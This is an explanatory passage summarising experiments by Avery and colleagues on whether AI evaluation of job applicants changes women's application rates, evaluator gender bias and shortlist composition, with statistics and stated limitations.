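Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated the effects of a policy, whereas Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, observed real applicants and evaluators during a search for a web developer in the United States. They used commercial software that asks five interview questions in a chat window and scores the typed answers. The software does not score résumés, but the experiments show how people's reactions to AI can affect the make-up of a shortlist.

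One experiment tested who completes a job application. The researchers invited 726 people who had expressed interest in the job to answer the application questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI would evaluate the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would.

| | Told a hiring team would evaluate | Told AI would evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed the application | 52% | 69% |
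| Men who completed the application | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of completed applications | 22% | 29% |

The changes in completion rates were statistically significant for both genders, but the difference in women's share of completed applications was not (p = 0.11), so the size of that effect is uncertain. In a separate survey of technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a human team than from AI, which may explain why more of them applied.

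In the other experiment, which tested evaluation, 507 people who worked in technology, most of them with hiring experience, each rated four applicants on a scale from 0 to 100. When evaluators saw first names, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. When the names were hidden, there was no gap, which is good evidence that the evaluators were reacting to gender and not to a difference in the applications.

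Evaluators who saw both the names and the AI's scores rated men only 1.1 points higher than women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI's own scores showed no significant gender gap. But the drop in the average gap, from 2.9 points to 1.1, was not statistically significant either. The evidence is stronger at the top of the ratings, which matters most for a shortlist. There, the gender gap changed by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02).

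To estimate the combined effect, Avery and colleagues built samples that matched the applicants and ratings from each version of the process. Using AI at both stages raised women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile of the ratings by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%. From this, they conclude that AI can more than double women's share of top applicants.

The two figures imply that women's share rose from about 5% to about 12.5%, still far below their 24% share of the people who had expressed interest. The result was exploratory and describes a constructed sample, not a shortlist that an employer used. In the middle of the ratings, the whole increase came from who completed the application, while near the top most of it came from how evaluators rated applicants.

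As of June 2026, the economics index EconPapers listed only working-paper versions of the study by Avery and colleagues. A later, larger experiment by the same team and another researcher produced a different result for applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,296 people applied for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. The researchers invited most of them to record video or audio answers to interview questions and told them whether AI or people would evaluate the recordings.

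Only 40% of those invited completed a recorded interview, and women's completion rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than men's. Telling applicants that AI would evaluate them made no significant difference overall, and women and men responded similarly, so the earlier experiment's increase in women's applications did not recur. Applicants may react differently to speaking on a recording than to typing answers, or attitudes to AI may have changed since that experiment, which took place in 2021 and 2022.

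The effect on evaluation was clearer. The AI tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men on average, while professional recruiters scored the same women slightly lower than the men. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores.

That difference alone does not show which shortlists were fairer. The recruiters may have undervalued women, or the tool may have overvalued something more common in women's answers. Hiding names revealed bias in the earlier experiment, but this one had no similar check because recruiters heard or saw every applicant.

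Later outcomes provide some support for the AI's scores. The researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later, and the AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would find a new job or hold a senior position. But these outcomes depend on other employers' decisions, so they may contain some of the same bias the comparison was meant to detect.
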